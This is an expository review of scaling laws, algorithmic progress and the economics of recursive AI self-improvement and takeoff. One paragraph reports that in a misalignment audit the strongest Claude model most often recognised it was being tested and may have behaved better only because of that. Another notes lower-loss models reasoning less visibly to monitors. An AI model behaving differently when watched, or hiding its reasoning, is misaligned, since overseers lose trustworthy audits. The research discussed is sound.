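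In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tried to separate progress that comes with lower pretraining loss from progress that doesn't, using open-weight reasoning models. Among models with equal pretraining loss, the ECI score rose 52 per cent as fast as it did for the best of these models overall (95 per cent confidence interval 35 to 75 per cent). The result was much the same whether he measured loss on code, web text or a mixture. On that estimate, a planner that tracked only loss would miss roughly half of recent progress. Ivanov is unsure whether the figure applies to the leading closed models.

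### Kaplan's case against relying on loss

Pachocki published OpenAI's record to support a proposal that developers adopt common limits on loss, and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. According to 机器之心's summary, his reasons are that loss condenses a wide range of abilities into one number, doesn't reach a ceiling the way ordinary tests do, and is available before reinforcement learning begins. Kaplan accepted that loss is useful for research and early warning, but described three drawbacks of using it as a limit. The first is that it misses the gains from reinforcement learning.

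The second is that developers could raise the loss without harming the product. They could change how the learning rate falls at the end of training, add further training objectives, or let the format of the test text differ from that of the training text. Customers don't pay for low loss, so a developer would have almost nothing to lose by reporting a high one. To get a poor score on a broad capability index, it would have to weaken its product or cheat on the tests. A planner forecasting its own successor has no reason to fool itself, but it could still mistake a higher loss caused by such a change for a drop in ability.

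Third, a limit on pretraining might push developers towards heavy reinforcement learning on smaller, cheaper models. Kaplan thinks that could be more dangerous, because a mistake in one reward can teach a model bad behaviour, and Anthropic uses thousands of training tasks, each with its own reward. He compared four recent Claude models that had gone through similar training after pretraining. In an automated audit, the misalignment score fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, the strongest. Kaplan called this evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better only because it noticed the test.

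OpenAI has found that models with lower loss can do more without writing out their reasoning, and it is concerned because this leaves people less to monitor. Kaplan agreed that this happens but argued that better pretraining would also strengthen the models that do the monitoring.

### Why loss and capability trends have diverged

METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI models, estimates that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did before. If ability followed loss, capability scores should have started rising much faster at the same time. Neither the ECI nor METR's own index shows such a change.

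Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) summarises a research note of 5 December in which three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, offered an explanation for the gap between perplexity and capability scores. They think models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, for example to reason at length, and both indices let models use many of them. Progress in that skill can raise scores while loss barely moves. The balance between lowering loss and using tokens better has varied among OpenAI's models, so progress on one may have slowed as progress on the other sped up. METR presents this as a possible explanation and reviews such notes less than its full reports.

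The history before 2026 fits the idea. Mowshowitz observes that the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, even though the models improved a great deal. The research group Epoch AI found that progress in capabilities sped up at about the time developers began using more reinforcement learning, more compute for running models, and written reasoning. Progress didn't speed up on WeirdML V2, a coding test that gives a model five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have focused little on such conditions in recent reinforcement learning.

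*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread running since 2024, breaks the trend down by company. The rate of improvement roughly doubled for OpenAI in mid-to-late 2024 and for Anthropic in late 2025. nostalgebraist suggests that both speedups came from starting large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which Anthropic did later, whereas many people attribute Anthropic's speedup to AI agents helping with development. If nostalgebraist is right, a planner fitting a trend to Anthropic's models could easily mistake the effect of a new training method for evidence that AI was already speeding up its own development.

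### Scaling laws for the later stages

A planner could try to fill the gap with separate laws for reinforcement learning and for the compute used to run a model. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by a single graphics processor) to look for the first kind. They fitted this curve to the share of problems a model solved:

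R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the share the model solves before reinforcement learning, C is the compute spent on that training, and A is the share at which the curve levels off. C_mid is the compute that produces half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. If a model starts at 20 per cent and A is 60 per cent, it reaches 40 per cent when C equals C_mid.

With a stable training method, the team extrapolated from early training to predict the results of a 100,000 GPU-hour run. Some choices of method changed the ceiling, A, while others mostly changed how quickly the model approached it. A planner would therefore have to compare methods by their extrapolated results, since the one that was ahead early on might finish behind. It would also have to refit the curve for a successor with different pretraining, because the pretraining law doesn't give R₀ or A.

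The simplest way to use more compute after training is repeated sampling. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p at 1 per cent, ten attempts succeed about 10 per cent of the time and 100 attempts about 63 per cent. A successor with p at 2 per cent has about the same chance of success with 50 attempts as the original model has with 100. Doubling the success rate therefore helps about as much as doubling the compute for attempts, as long as p is small and something, such as a proof checker, can pick out the correct answer. Open-ended research often has no such checker, so extra attempts help less.

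### Do small exponents mean poor returns?

Ord argues in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) that scaling laws are evidence of poor returns. In the 2020 study, loss fell in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.050, so halving the loss took 2^20, or about a million, times as much compute. Computer scientists rarely call a problem tractable if the compute it needs grows as the twentieth power of the quality they want. Ord adds that GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times as much compute as the one before, and that people would expect a noticeable improvement from so large an increase in any other resource. He makes the same point about o1, whose mathematics scores rose in a straight line when OpenAI plotted them against compute on a logarithmic axis. Each equal gain in accuracy therefore needed several times as much compute as the last.

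Ord's arithmetic is right, but his conclusion depends on whether the planner wants to halve the total loss or only the reducible part. Under the refitted Chinchilla formula, no amount of compute could halve a total loss of 2.553, because the result would be below the irreducible loss of about 1.82. That makes the returns look even worse, as Ord says of the 2022 study. But halving the reducible loss, the part above 1.82, takes only about 49 times as much compute. If ability depends mostly on the reducible loss, the twentieth power greatly exaggerates the difficulty.

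Small gains per token also multiply over long texts. A model with a loss of 0.76 per token gives a typical 100-token passage e^15, or about three million, times the probability that a model with a loss of 0.91 gives it, provided both models split the text in the same way. Long tasks can magnify small improvements too. If any mistake ruins a 100-step job, a system that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time finishes about 37 per cent of its jobs. Raising its accuracy to 99.5 per cent per step raises that to about 61 per cent.

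In a description of the GPT-4.5 team's approach, the software company Weights & Biases also wrote that even small improvements in loss can bring disproportionately large changes in behaviour. There is some support for this in OpenAI's own models: GPT-4.5 had about 3 per cent less loss than GPT-4o and scored ten points higher on the index, and neither was a reasoning model. But the index has no natural unit, so nobody can tell from the score alone whether ten points is a large return on the extra compute.

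Ord accepts much of this. He thinks financial returns could grow quickly even where technical measures improve slowly, and that very high costs might still be worth paying for AI that could replace much of human labour. He also allows that further scaling might produce systems that can find better training methods themselves. For a planner that wanted such a system, the value of a larger successor would depend on how much research the successor could do, which neither its loss nor its score on a general index measures directly.

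## What determines whether self-improvement pays for itself?

If an AI's successor could do research, it might help build a better successor of its own. Progress would speed up only if each round of improvement added enough to the next. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good concluded that once a machine could design better machines, "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) quotes Good but argues that an explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or some other input runs short.

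In *Intelligence explosion microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) called returns on cognitive reinvestment the key issue. These returns are how much an AI gains by using its abilities to develop better hardware or algorithms. People had argued about this from evidence as loose as the progress of chess programs. Yudkowsky proposed that each side write down a return-on-investment curve to help identify which assumptions history had already ruled out.

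*Evidence on recursive self-improvement from current ML*, a forum post from late 2022, bases its model on nuclear fission. Each unit of improvement leads to k further units. If k is 0.9, the gains shrink each round and never add up to more than ten units. If k is 1.1, they grow, and the fiftieth round alone adds more than 100 units. It is hard to work out k for a real AI laboratory, which also needs chips, data and people.

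### The feedback loop as a formula

Cunningham and colleagues adapt a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Its central quantity is algorithmic efficiency (A), the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given capability. If researchers halve that compute, A doubles. Capability depends on A and on the training compute available. Improvements to A come from human researchers and, increasingly, from AI systems, which contribute more as they become more capable.

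The strength of each link is an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1 per cent and the others stay fixed. In a power law, the elasticity is simply the exponent. The loop needs three of them:

- u is the elasticity of new improvements to A itself. It is low if past discoveries have used up the easy ideas.
- v is the elasticity of new improvements to capability.
- w is the elasticity of capability to A.

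Suppose A rises by 1 per cent while the human staff and the hardware stay the same. The amount that research adds to A each year changes by u per cent directly. Capability also rises by w per cent, which changes the yearly addition by a further v × w per cent. For A to grow at a faster percentage rate than before, the yearly addition must have risen by more than A did, so the condition is:

u + v × w > 1

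Cunningham and colleagues call the result a self-sustaining acceleration because progress speeds up without growth in outside inputs such as human labour or hardware.

Take two laboratories where u is 0.4 and w is 2. In the first, v is 0.2, so the total is 0.4 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.8. In the second, v is 0.4 and the total is 1.2. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(−0.2) in the first laboratory and by 2^0.2 in the second. If both need six months for the first doubling, the later ones take this long:

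| Doubling of A | Total elasticity 0.8 | Total elasticity 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 6.0 months | 6.0 months |
| 2nd | 6.9 months | 5.2 months |
| 3rd | 7.9 months | 4.5 months |
| 5th | 10.4 months | 3.4 months |
| 10th | 20.9 months | 1.7 months |

Ten doublings take the first laboratory about ten years and the second less than three. The first still improves its AI a thousandfold, and it could keep up its original pace by adding staff and hardware, as real laboratories have done. The formula gives the second laboratory infinitely many doublings within four years. No real system could do that, so the elasticities would have to fall at some point.

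### Where the scaling law enters

A scaling law helps estimate w. If doubling algorithmic efficiency, A, is worth exactly as much as doubling the hardware, so that capability depends only on A multiplied by training compute, then w equals the elasticity of capability to training compute. Cunningham and colleagues write that this elasticity is precisely what scaling-law studies estimate. The equality fails if the gains from better algorithms depend on the size of the training run, and Gundlach and colleagues found that they do.

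Their description also slightly overstates what scaling laws predict, since most predict loss rather than capability. To relate compute to capability, Cunningham and colleagues define capability as e raised to the power of a model's ECI score. From data on existing models, they find that w, the exponent relating compute to capability, is about 6.5. At that value, doubling training compute adds about 4.5 points to the ECI score.

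A planner with only the refitted Chinchilla formula could define capability as the inverse of the reducible loss, which would make w 0.178. Such a small w doesn't by itself mean that self-improvement can't sustain itself, because the size of w depends on the units of capability, and v changes in the opposite direction, so their product stays the same. On this definition, doubling A cuts the reducible loss by about 12 per cent. The outcome depends on how much more research a model with that reduction would do, which no scaling law gives. Scaling laws also don't give u, which depends on how many good ideas remain.

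### A threshold of 15 per cent

To put numbers on the condition, Cunningham and colleagues combine human researchers, AI researchers and the compute for experiments into one quantity, research effort. The elasticity v then has two parts. One is λ, the elasticity of new improvements to research effort, and the other is m, the elasticity of research effort to AI capability. Replacing v with λ × m and rearranging gives:

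λ/(1 − u) × m × w > 1

The first factor is the return to research, r. It can be estimated from historical growth rates without knowing λ or u separately. If research effort grows at a rate g_R and A at a rate g_A, the yearly addition to A grows at λ × g_R + u × g_A. When A grows at a constant rate, its yearly addition grows at that same rate, so λ × g_R = (1 − u) × g_A. Therefore r = λ/(1 − u) = g_A/g_R.

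The economists take g_A from an estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples every year. Staff and experimental compute at the leading laboratories have also been roughly tripling, so r is about 1. With w at 6.5, m must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra ECI point must raise research effort by more than about 15 per cent. Equivalently, doubling research effort doubles efficiency, which adds 4.5 points, so 4.5 points must be enough to double research effort again.

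No study has measured m. As a rough guide, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 alongside its coding agent Claude Code, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume that AI gave engineers no clear benefit in February 2025. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point. Research effort would have had to rise about twelvefold over the same 16 points to reach the threshold.

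### How fragile the calibration is

Most of the known problems with the 9 per cent figure suggest it is too high. The engineers were judging their own productivity, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. Engineering labour is also only one input to research. According to Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), compute accounts for about two thirds of research spending at OpenAI. If labour makes up the other third, and the elasticity of research effort with respect to labour equals that share, quadrupling labour raises research effort only 1.6-fold, or about 3 per cent per point.

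However, 9 per cent is an average over more than a year, and the recent figure may be higher. If research effort had doubled over the last four of the 16 points, it would already be growing fast enough to pass the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe that m is rising and cite several signs. In a test of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 per cent for Claude models from 2025. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

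The threshold is just as uncertain. One of the higher estimates of algorithmic progress, tenfold a year, would raise r to about 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7 per cent, so the 9 per cent would be enough. But if research effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year, as OpenAI's figure may indicate, r is lower and the threshold is higher. The estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples comes from a 2024 study, so it predates that growth.

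A second way to estimate m starts from Cunningham and colleagues' suggestion to treat AI research labour as the number of AI researchers multiplied by their capability raised to the power γ. Then m is γ times the share of research spending that goes on running those AI researchers. Estimates of γ from older data range from 0.15 to 0.3. Even at the top of that range, m reaches 0.15 only if running AI researchers takes about half of all research spending. No laboratory has published that share.

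In a note for METR (2026), two of the economists, Whitfill and Cunningham, call the calibration very loose and a first draft. They consider the effect of capability on algorithmic progress the most uncertain link, and they can't rule out a substantial acceleration. A planner inside a laboratory would be better placed to do the calibration, because it could give two generations of models the same research problems and compare the results, and it would know how the laboratory divided its budget.

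### More favourable estimates

Eth and Davidson (2025) asked what would happen once AI had taken over all the research. If each AI researcher needs half the compute, the same chips can run twice as many. If research effort grows in proportion to A as a result, then m × w equals 1 and the condition becomes r > 1, which means each doubling of research effort must more than double algorithmic efficiency.

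*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares published estimates of r. One puts r between 1 and 4, and any value above 1 would be enough for an acceleration. Other central estimates run from 0.83, for computer chess, to 1.89, for language models.

The estimate of r depends heavily on what counts as research. Ho and Whitfill obtained 1.89 by using the number of published papers as a measure of effort. But a paper in one field often helps another. Language models, for instance, use residual connections, which owe much to work on computer vision. When Ho and Whitfill used OpenAI's own staff and compute instead, their figures implied an r of about 0.96. That measure leaves out academic research, which also benefits OpenAI. Academic staff and compute have probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's, so including them would lower the measured growth of inputs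 and raise r.

### Can more researchers make up for fewer experiments?

An army of AI researchers might produce ideas faster than a fixed stock of chips could test them. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily labour can replace compute in research. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derive the condition for an explosion after full automation:

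| Elasticity of substitution | Condition | Effect of fixed compute |
|---|---|---|
| σ above 1 | u + λ > 1, or r > 1 | Extra labour can make up for it |
| σ equal to 1 | u + (1 − s) × λ > 1, where s is compute's share of research | It reduces the return to extra labour |
| σ below 1 | u > 1 | It puts a ceiling on research effort |

The last condition is very hard to meet. If u were above 1, a fixed staff of human researchers could set off an explosion without help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

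In the middle case, where compute's share is two thirds, only a third of the return to research remains when labour grows alone. Ho and Whitfill point out that this puts all their own estimates below 1. Their estimate for language models, for example, falls from 1.89 to 0.63. To pass the threshold, r would have to exceed 3. Every central estimate in Tadepalli's comparison is below 3, and only three of the ranges, including Eth and Davidson's, extend above it.

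To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering 27 company-years between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over that time, and companies responded by using far more compute per employee, as they should if the two are good substitutes. The resulting estimate of σ was 2.58.

The result reversed when Whitfill and Wu assumed that useful experiments must grow along with the largest models. A given amount of compute became cheaper, but training runs grew so fast that an experiment near the size of the latest model became more expensive, even relative to wages. Under this assumption, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

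Both figures are uncertain. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on research compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute, based on a single report about OpenAI in 2024. The method relies on changes over time, so a constant error in that fraction wouldn't affect the results, but a rise or fall in the true fraction could distort both. When they calculated the price of compute a different way, the first estimate dropped from 2.58, which indicates substitutes, to 0.89, which indicates complements.

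Even if σ is below 1, the ceiling on the speed-up may be high. Tom Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* gives an example, equivalent to a σ of about 0.83, in which an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would speed up software progress about 30-fold. At that rate, a decade of software research would take four months.

### Scaling laws as a substitute for large experiments

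Because of the bottleneck, scaling laws also matter in a way that the elasticity w doesn't capture. Whitfill and Wu include a factor, x, for how well researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. If a run with a thousandth of the compute is as informative as a full-sized one, x is 1,000, and the same chips can carry out 1,000 times as many useful experiments. Researchers can rely on small runs only if they know how results change with scale.

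A constant x doesn't change the condition for an explosion, because it raises the level of research effort without changing how effort responds to further improvement. It could, however, greatly change the speed of improvement. If σ is near zero, experiments limit the pace of research, and a planner that had to test every idea at full size would have only a thousandth as many useful experiments as one for which x was 1,000. If labour can easily replace experiments, the same planner could make up much of the loss by thinking harder about which experiments to run. Scaling knowledge is therefore most valuable when compute is scarce and hard to replace with labour.

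Ho and Whitfill propose experiments to settle the dispute. A laboratory could give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and see how much each group discovers, or check how often methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones. The second test would need a training run at the largest scale, which few organisations can afford.

### More AI researchers or better ones?

In the standard model of research, enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He therefore separates efficiency (the amount of research AI can do with a given amount of compute) from capability (the share of research tasks AI can do at all).

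Both must improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks ever faster but has to wait for people to do the rest. If only capability improves, the same AI workforce has to spread itself over more tasks. Tadepalli calculates a return for each, and both have to be above 1:

| | Central estimate | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Return on efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
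| Return on capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 |

The capability figure uses METR's measure, which is the length, in human working time, of the longest tasks that AI completes half the time. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of this length automates about 60 per cent of the research work that still needs people.

He then drew 200,000 combinations of values from the plausible ranges. In 49 per cent of them, both returns exceeded 1. He warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. The model also leaves out the compute needed for experiments and training, so it can't settle the dispute over bottlenecks.

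In the simulation, learning the rate of efficiency progress would help the forecast most, removing 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether an acceleration occurs. The input closest to a scaling law is the share of recent capability growth that came from software rather than from more training compute, and learning it would remove only 1 per cent. By this measure, a planner would gain far more from a good record of efficiency progress than from scaling laws. But scaling laws may have helped to produce such a record, since researchers often need them to separate the effect of better methods from that of more compute.

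### Why an acceleration might stall

An AI that is good at only some kinds of research could cause what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half of the compute, and AI can improve only one. Cutting that process's compute by a factor of 100 reduces the total from 1 to 0.505. Efficiency almost doubles, but further work on that process can achieve almost nothing. Some improvements also have a natural limit. If software uses a chip at 50 per cent of its capacity, better use of the chip can at most double its speed.

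METR found signs of such a limit when it set AI agents to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors needed about $2,500 of labour for each 1 per cent of extra speed, and their returns fell much more slowly. The data on the agents' progress came from a single run on one task.

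A planner that measured its returns during such a spurt could badly overestimate later returns. To avoid this, it would need to know how much of the remaining compute each part of training used, and whether AI was any good at improving that part.

### Does a power law rule out a rapid takeoff?

The 2022 forum post tried to estimate Yudkowsky's k from scaling laws. It observed that every known law was a power law with a small exponent, which seemed to put k below 1 and make a rapid takeoff through scaling alone unlikely.

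The argument conflates two quantities. An exponent below 1 describes how performance responds to compute. For scaling to reinforce itself, better performance must also bring in more compute, for example by earning money to buy it. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in a larger version of their model. If spending on compute rises in proportion to income, the loop sustains an acceleration when the product of two elasticities, that of income with respect to capability and that of capability with respect to training compute, is above 1. With the Chinchilla exponent of 0.178, a 1 per cent improvement in reducible loss would have to raise income by at least 5.6 per cent. Whether it would do so depends on customers and investors, and can't be determined from the shape of the loss curve. The forum author recognised part of this, and named the link between lower loss and access to more compute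 as the main uncertainty.

Cunningham and colleagues expect the wider economic loops to be slower than the research loop. This supports a narrower version of the forum argument, in which scaling with existing methods is unlikely to produce a very sudden takeoff because it has to wait for new hardware. The forum author also hoped to measure k in small, safe models and extrapolate to larger ones, since scaling exponents had stayed nearly constant across many model sizes. But a constant exponent for loss doesn't guarantee a constant k, because research ability may depend on skills that appear only below a certain loss.

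The argument covers only scaling, so it leaves out the loop in which AI improves algorithms on existing hardware. The author called this the least understood area and knew of no automatically designed machine-learning method in wide use in 2022. According to Whitfill and Wu, by 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve agent had discovered improvements that cut language-model training time by 1 per cent.

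## Is the rate of algorithmic progress a more decisive input than the scaling exponent?

AlphaEvolve's 1 per cent saving in training time helps about as much as having 1 per cent more chips. Researchers express such savings as compute-equivalent gains. A new method has a compute-equivalent gain of 3 if it matches an older method's performance with a third of the training compute. The rate of algorithmic progress is how fast these gains build up, usually given as a multiple per year.

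In Tadepalli's simulation, learning the rate of algorithmic progress improved a forecast of self-improvement far more than learning anything close to a scaling law did. But researchers can't observe that rate directly and usually have to infer it using a scaling law.

### Reading progress off a scaling curve

In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) uses invented numbers to show how he thinks AI companies calculate algorithmic progress. A company trains its best 2025 model with 10^25 FLOP and its best 2026 model, using newer methods, with 3 × 10^25. It then finds the point on the scaling curve for the 2025 methods that matches the 2026 model. If that point is at 10^26 FLOP, the old methods would have needed 3.3 times as much compute as the new ones, so the gain for the year is 3.3.

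The rate of algorithmic progress, measured as a gain in effective compute, depends on the scaling exponent. Suppose a year of research removes a quarter of the reducible loss at the same compute. If reducible loss falls as compute to the power −0.178, as in the refitted Chinchilla formula, the research is equivalent to multiplying compute by 0.75^(−1/0.178), or about 5. With an exponent of −0.15 the multiplier is 6.8, and with −0.20 it is 4.2.

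### How fast has progress been?

The best-known estimate, from a 2024 analysis of hundreds of language models by Anson Ho and colleagues, is that the compute needed for a given performance fell about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, or 2.8-fold a year. This estimate describes past progress, and it may be too high even for that period. Gundlach and colleagues cite an argument by Parker Whitfill that the models with the best methods also tended to have the most compute, and that correcting for this could reduce the 22,000-fold estimate about tenfold.

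Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed to match the loss of GPT-2, a 2019 model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post, quotes a 2025 guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that progress is about fourfold a year.

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated algorithmic progress from capability instead of loss. They fitted a single scale to 1,324 test results from 179 models, which let them compare models that had never been evaluated on the same test. Their estimate of about sixfold a year is higher than earlier ones, though they consider it broadly consistent with them.

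Much larger estimates usually measure something different. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looks at the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute so far, and finds that the compute required fell 16- to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. That rate includes improvements made after pretraining. It also measures how quickly developers can reproduce a level of capability already reached, which should be easier than reaching it first, as a system trying to build the world's best model would have to do.

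In December 2026 Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. That figure includes reinforcement learning, according to a later clarification reported in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

Effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, gives a rough check of Kaplan's statement. Training compute for notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year. If algorithms improve threefold a year, they account for 44 per cent of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale, and if they improve sixfold, 56 per cent. At that rate of compute growth, algorithms contribute more than compute only if they improve more than 4.1-fold a year. At a company whose training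 compute grew more slowly, the threshold would be lower. Kaplan also says that public estimates of the compute behind Claude models have typically been too high. Outsiders who relied on them would have overestimated the contribution of hardware and underestimated that of research.

### Testing the two inputs against each other

Suppose a planner has a fixed amount of training compute and wants to forecast its loss after two years of research. If efficiency grows by a factor g each year and the scaling exponent for compute is s, the share of reducible loss that remains is:

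(g²)^(−s)

The logarithm of that share is −2 × s × ln g. Because the exponent s is multiplied by ln g, the logarithm of the yearly gain, a 10 per cent error in either has the same effect. If a planner assumes sixfold progress but the true ln g is 10 per cent higher, the true figure is about 7.2-fold.

The formula therefore gives neither input more weight. What matters is how uncertain each one is. This table shows the share of reducible loss that remains after two years:

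| Yearly efficiency gain | Exponent 0.15 | Exponent 0.178 | Exponent 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 72% | 68% | 64% |
| 6-fold | 58% | 53% | 49% |
| 10-fold | 50% | 44% | 40% |

Varying the rate of progress (down the middle column) changes the forecast by 24 percentage points, while varying the scaling exponent (along the middle row) changes it by 9. The rate appears more important only because its range is wider. The logarithm of 10 is 2.1 times the logarithm of 3, whereas 0.20 is 1.33 times 0.15.

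Choosing another range would nearly remove the difference. Gundlach and colleagues found an exponent of 0.093 for a modern network on their own data. With sixfold progress, that exponent leaves 72 per cent of the reducible loss, compared with 53 per cent for 0.178. A planner that borrowed its exponent from the literature could therefore be as badly wrong as one that borrowed its rate of progress. But a planner can measure the exponent for its own data by training a series of models, whereas it can't run a comparable experiment to predict next year's discoveries.

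Errors in the exponent can also cancel out. The planner whose research removed a quarter of the reducible loss in a year will forecast that another such year removes a quarter of what remains, whether it calls the first year a 6.8-fold gain with an exponent of 0.15 or a 4.2-fold gain with an exponent of 0.20. It could make the same forecast without the exponent by extending its record of loss at fixed compute. The exponent matters again when the planner must choose between hiring researchers and buying chips, because it needs to know whether a year of research is worth 4.2 or 6.8 times the hardware.

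### Improvements that work better at scale

The sensitivity test applies the same efficiency gain to training runs of every size. Gundlach and colleagues tested that assumption by trying to rebuild the 22,000-fold gain from its parts.

The researchers began with ablations, experiments that remove or reverse one improvement at a time, on a small transformer, the network design behind almost all current language models. For each improvement, they measured how much compute the model needed to reach a set loss with and without it. Changes to the learning-rate schedule made almost no difference. Better optimisers and better ways of keeping the numbers inside the network in a stable range helped more, but each reduced the compute needed by a factor of less than 2.

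The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate results, including the switch from older networks to transformers, gives a predicted 21.7-fold gain, but the team measured only 7.9-fold when they applied all the changes together. Adding generous published estimates for better data, better tokenisation and mixture-of-experts designs, in which only part of the network processes each token, brought the total to about 76-fold. The 2024 estimate was roughly 290 times that total.

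They then looked for the missing gains at larger scale. Before transformers, the leading design for language was the LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads text one token at a time and carries forward a running summary. The team trained LSTMs and transformers of between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters on the same web text, tuned the learning rate for each design, and fitted a scaling law to each:

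| Network | Scaling exponent for compute |
|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.067 |
| Transformer with early components | 0.089 |
| Modern transformer | 0.093 |

The transformer's steeper slope makes its advantage grow with compute. If the old design has exponent p and the new one q, the compute-equivalent gain grows as C^(1 − p/q), where C is the old design's compute. For the LSTM and the modern transformer that is C^0.28, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the advantage by about 1.9. The team measured a 7.9-fold advantage at a high loss and a 29-fold advantage at a lower one. The two transformers have nearly the same slope, so the improvements that separate them give about the same gain at any size.

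Extending the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for 2023, the team estimated these gains:

| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 |
| The 2020 scaling law to the 2022 scaling law | 3.7 |
| All the improvements that do not depend on scale | 2.6 |
| Total | about 3,360 |

On a logarithmic scale, the two scale-dependent changes account for 88 per cent of the total gain. Most of the apparently steady progress would then have come from these two changes, which became more valuable each year as compute grew. For someone training at 10^16 FLOP, the same decade or so of research may have brought only a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would have brought from hardware.

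### How far to trust the reconstruction

The figure of 352 rests on a long extrapolation. By the 6ND rule, the largest transformer in the scaling experiments took about 2 × 10^17 FLOP, so the 2023 budget is about 60,000 times as large. When the team varied the gap between the two exponents by 25 per cent, or less than 0.007, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The upper figure exceeds the 22,000 they set out to explain. Here the measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on the scaling exponent, so the two aren't competing inputs. A small error in the exponent can change a decade of measured progress about 70-fold.

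The LSTM's exponent is probably the less reliable of the two. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. They acknowledge that better settings could narrow the gap. Similarly, people long thought the optimiser SGD was much worse than Adam for training transformers, until someone found settings that nearly eliminated the difference. Some earlier studies found that changing the network design barely affected the exponent, although a study of speech models also found that transformers scale better than LSTMs.

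Other evidence suggests that the reconstruction is incomplete. The 700-fold gain in reaching GPT-2's loss is measured from 2019, when GPT-2 was already a transformer, so the switch from LSTMs cannot explain any of it. Some may come from software that uses chips better, since the figure measures training time, but better data and newer optimisers must also have contributed. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a reply to the forum post on algorithmic progress, estimates a roughly twofold gain from a recent optimiser called Muon. It also compares families of models on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, and finds a more than tenfold gain without training on the output of other models. Gundlach and colleagues covered innovations only up to 2023 and ran no experiments on data.

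The point about measurement survives these doubts, as long as some improvements depend on scale. If a laboratory trains the same kind of mixture-of-experts transformer every year, inventing nothing and only increasing the compute, its algorithmic efficiency grows by about 63 per cent a year when measured against an LSTM but stays at 2 when measured against an ordinary transformer. A planner that found the 63 per cent figure in a table and took it as a forecast of what research would add could expect progress that won't happen.

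An improvement that depends on scale may look unremarkable, or even harmful, in a small experiment. To find such improvements with little compute, a planner has to train each candidate at several sizes and compare the slopes of their scaling curves. Scaling-law research uses this method, which would be useful even to a planner that had never seen a published exponent.

### Progress when compute stops growing

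An AI improving itself on a fixed stock of chips could not rely on larger training runs to make old discoveries more valuable. If most past algorithmic progress came from this effect, the AI's progress would be slower than the historical rate.

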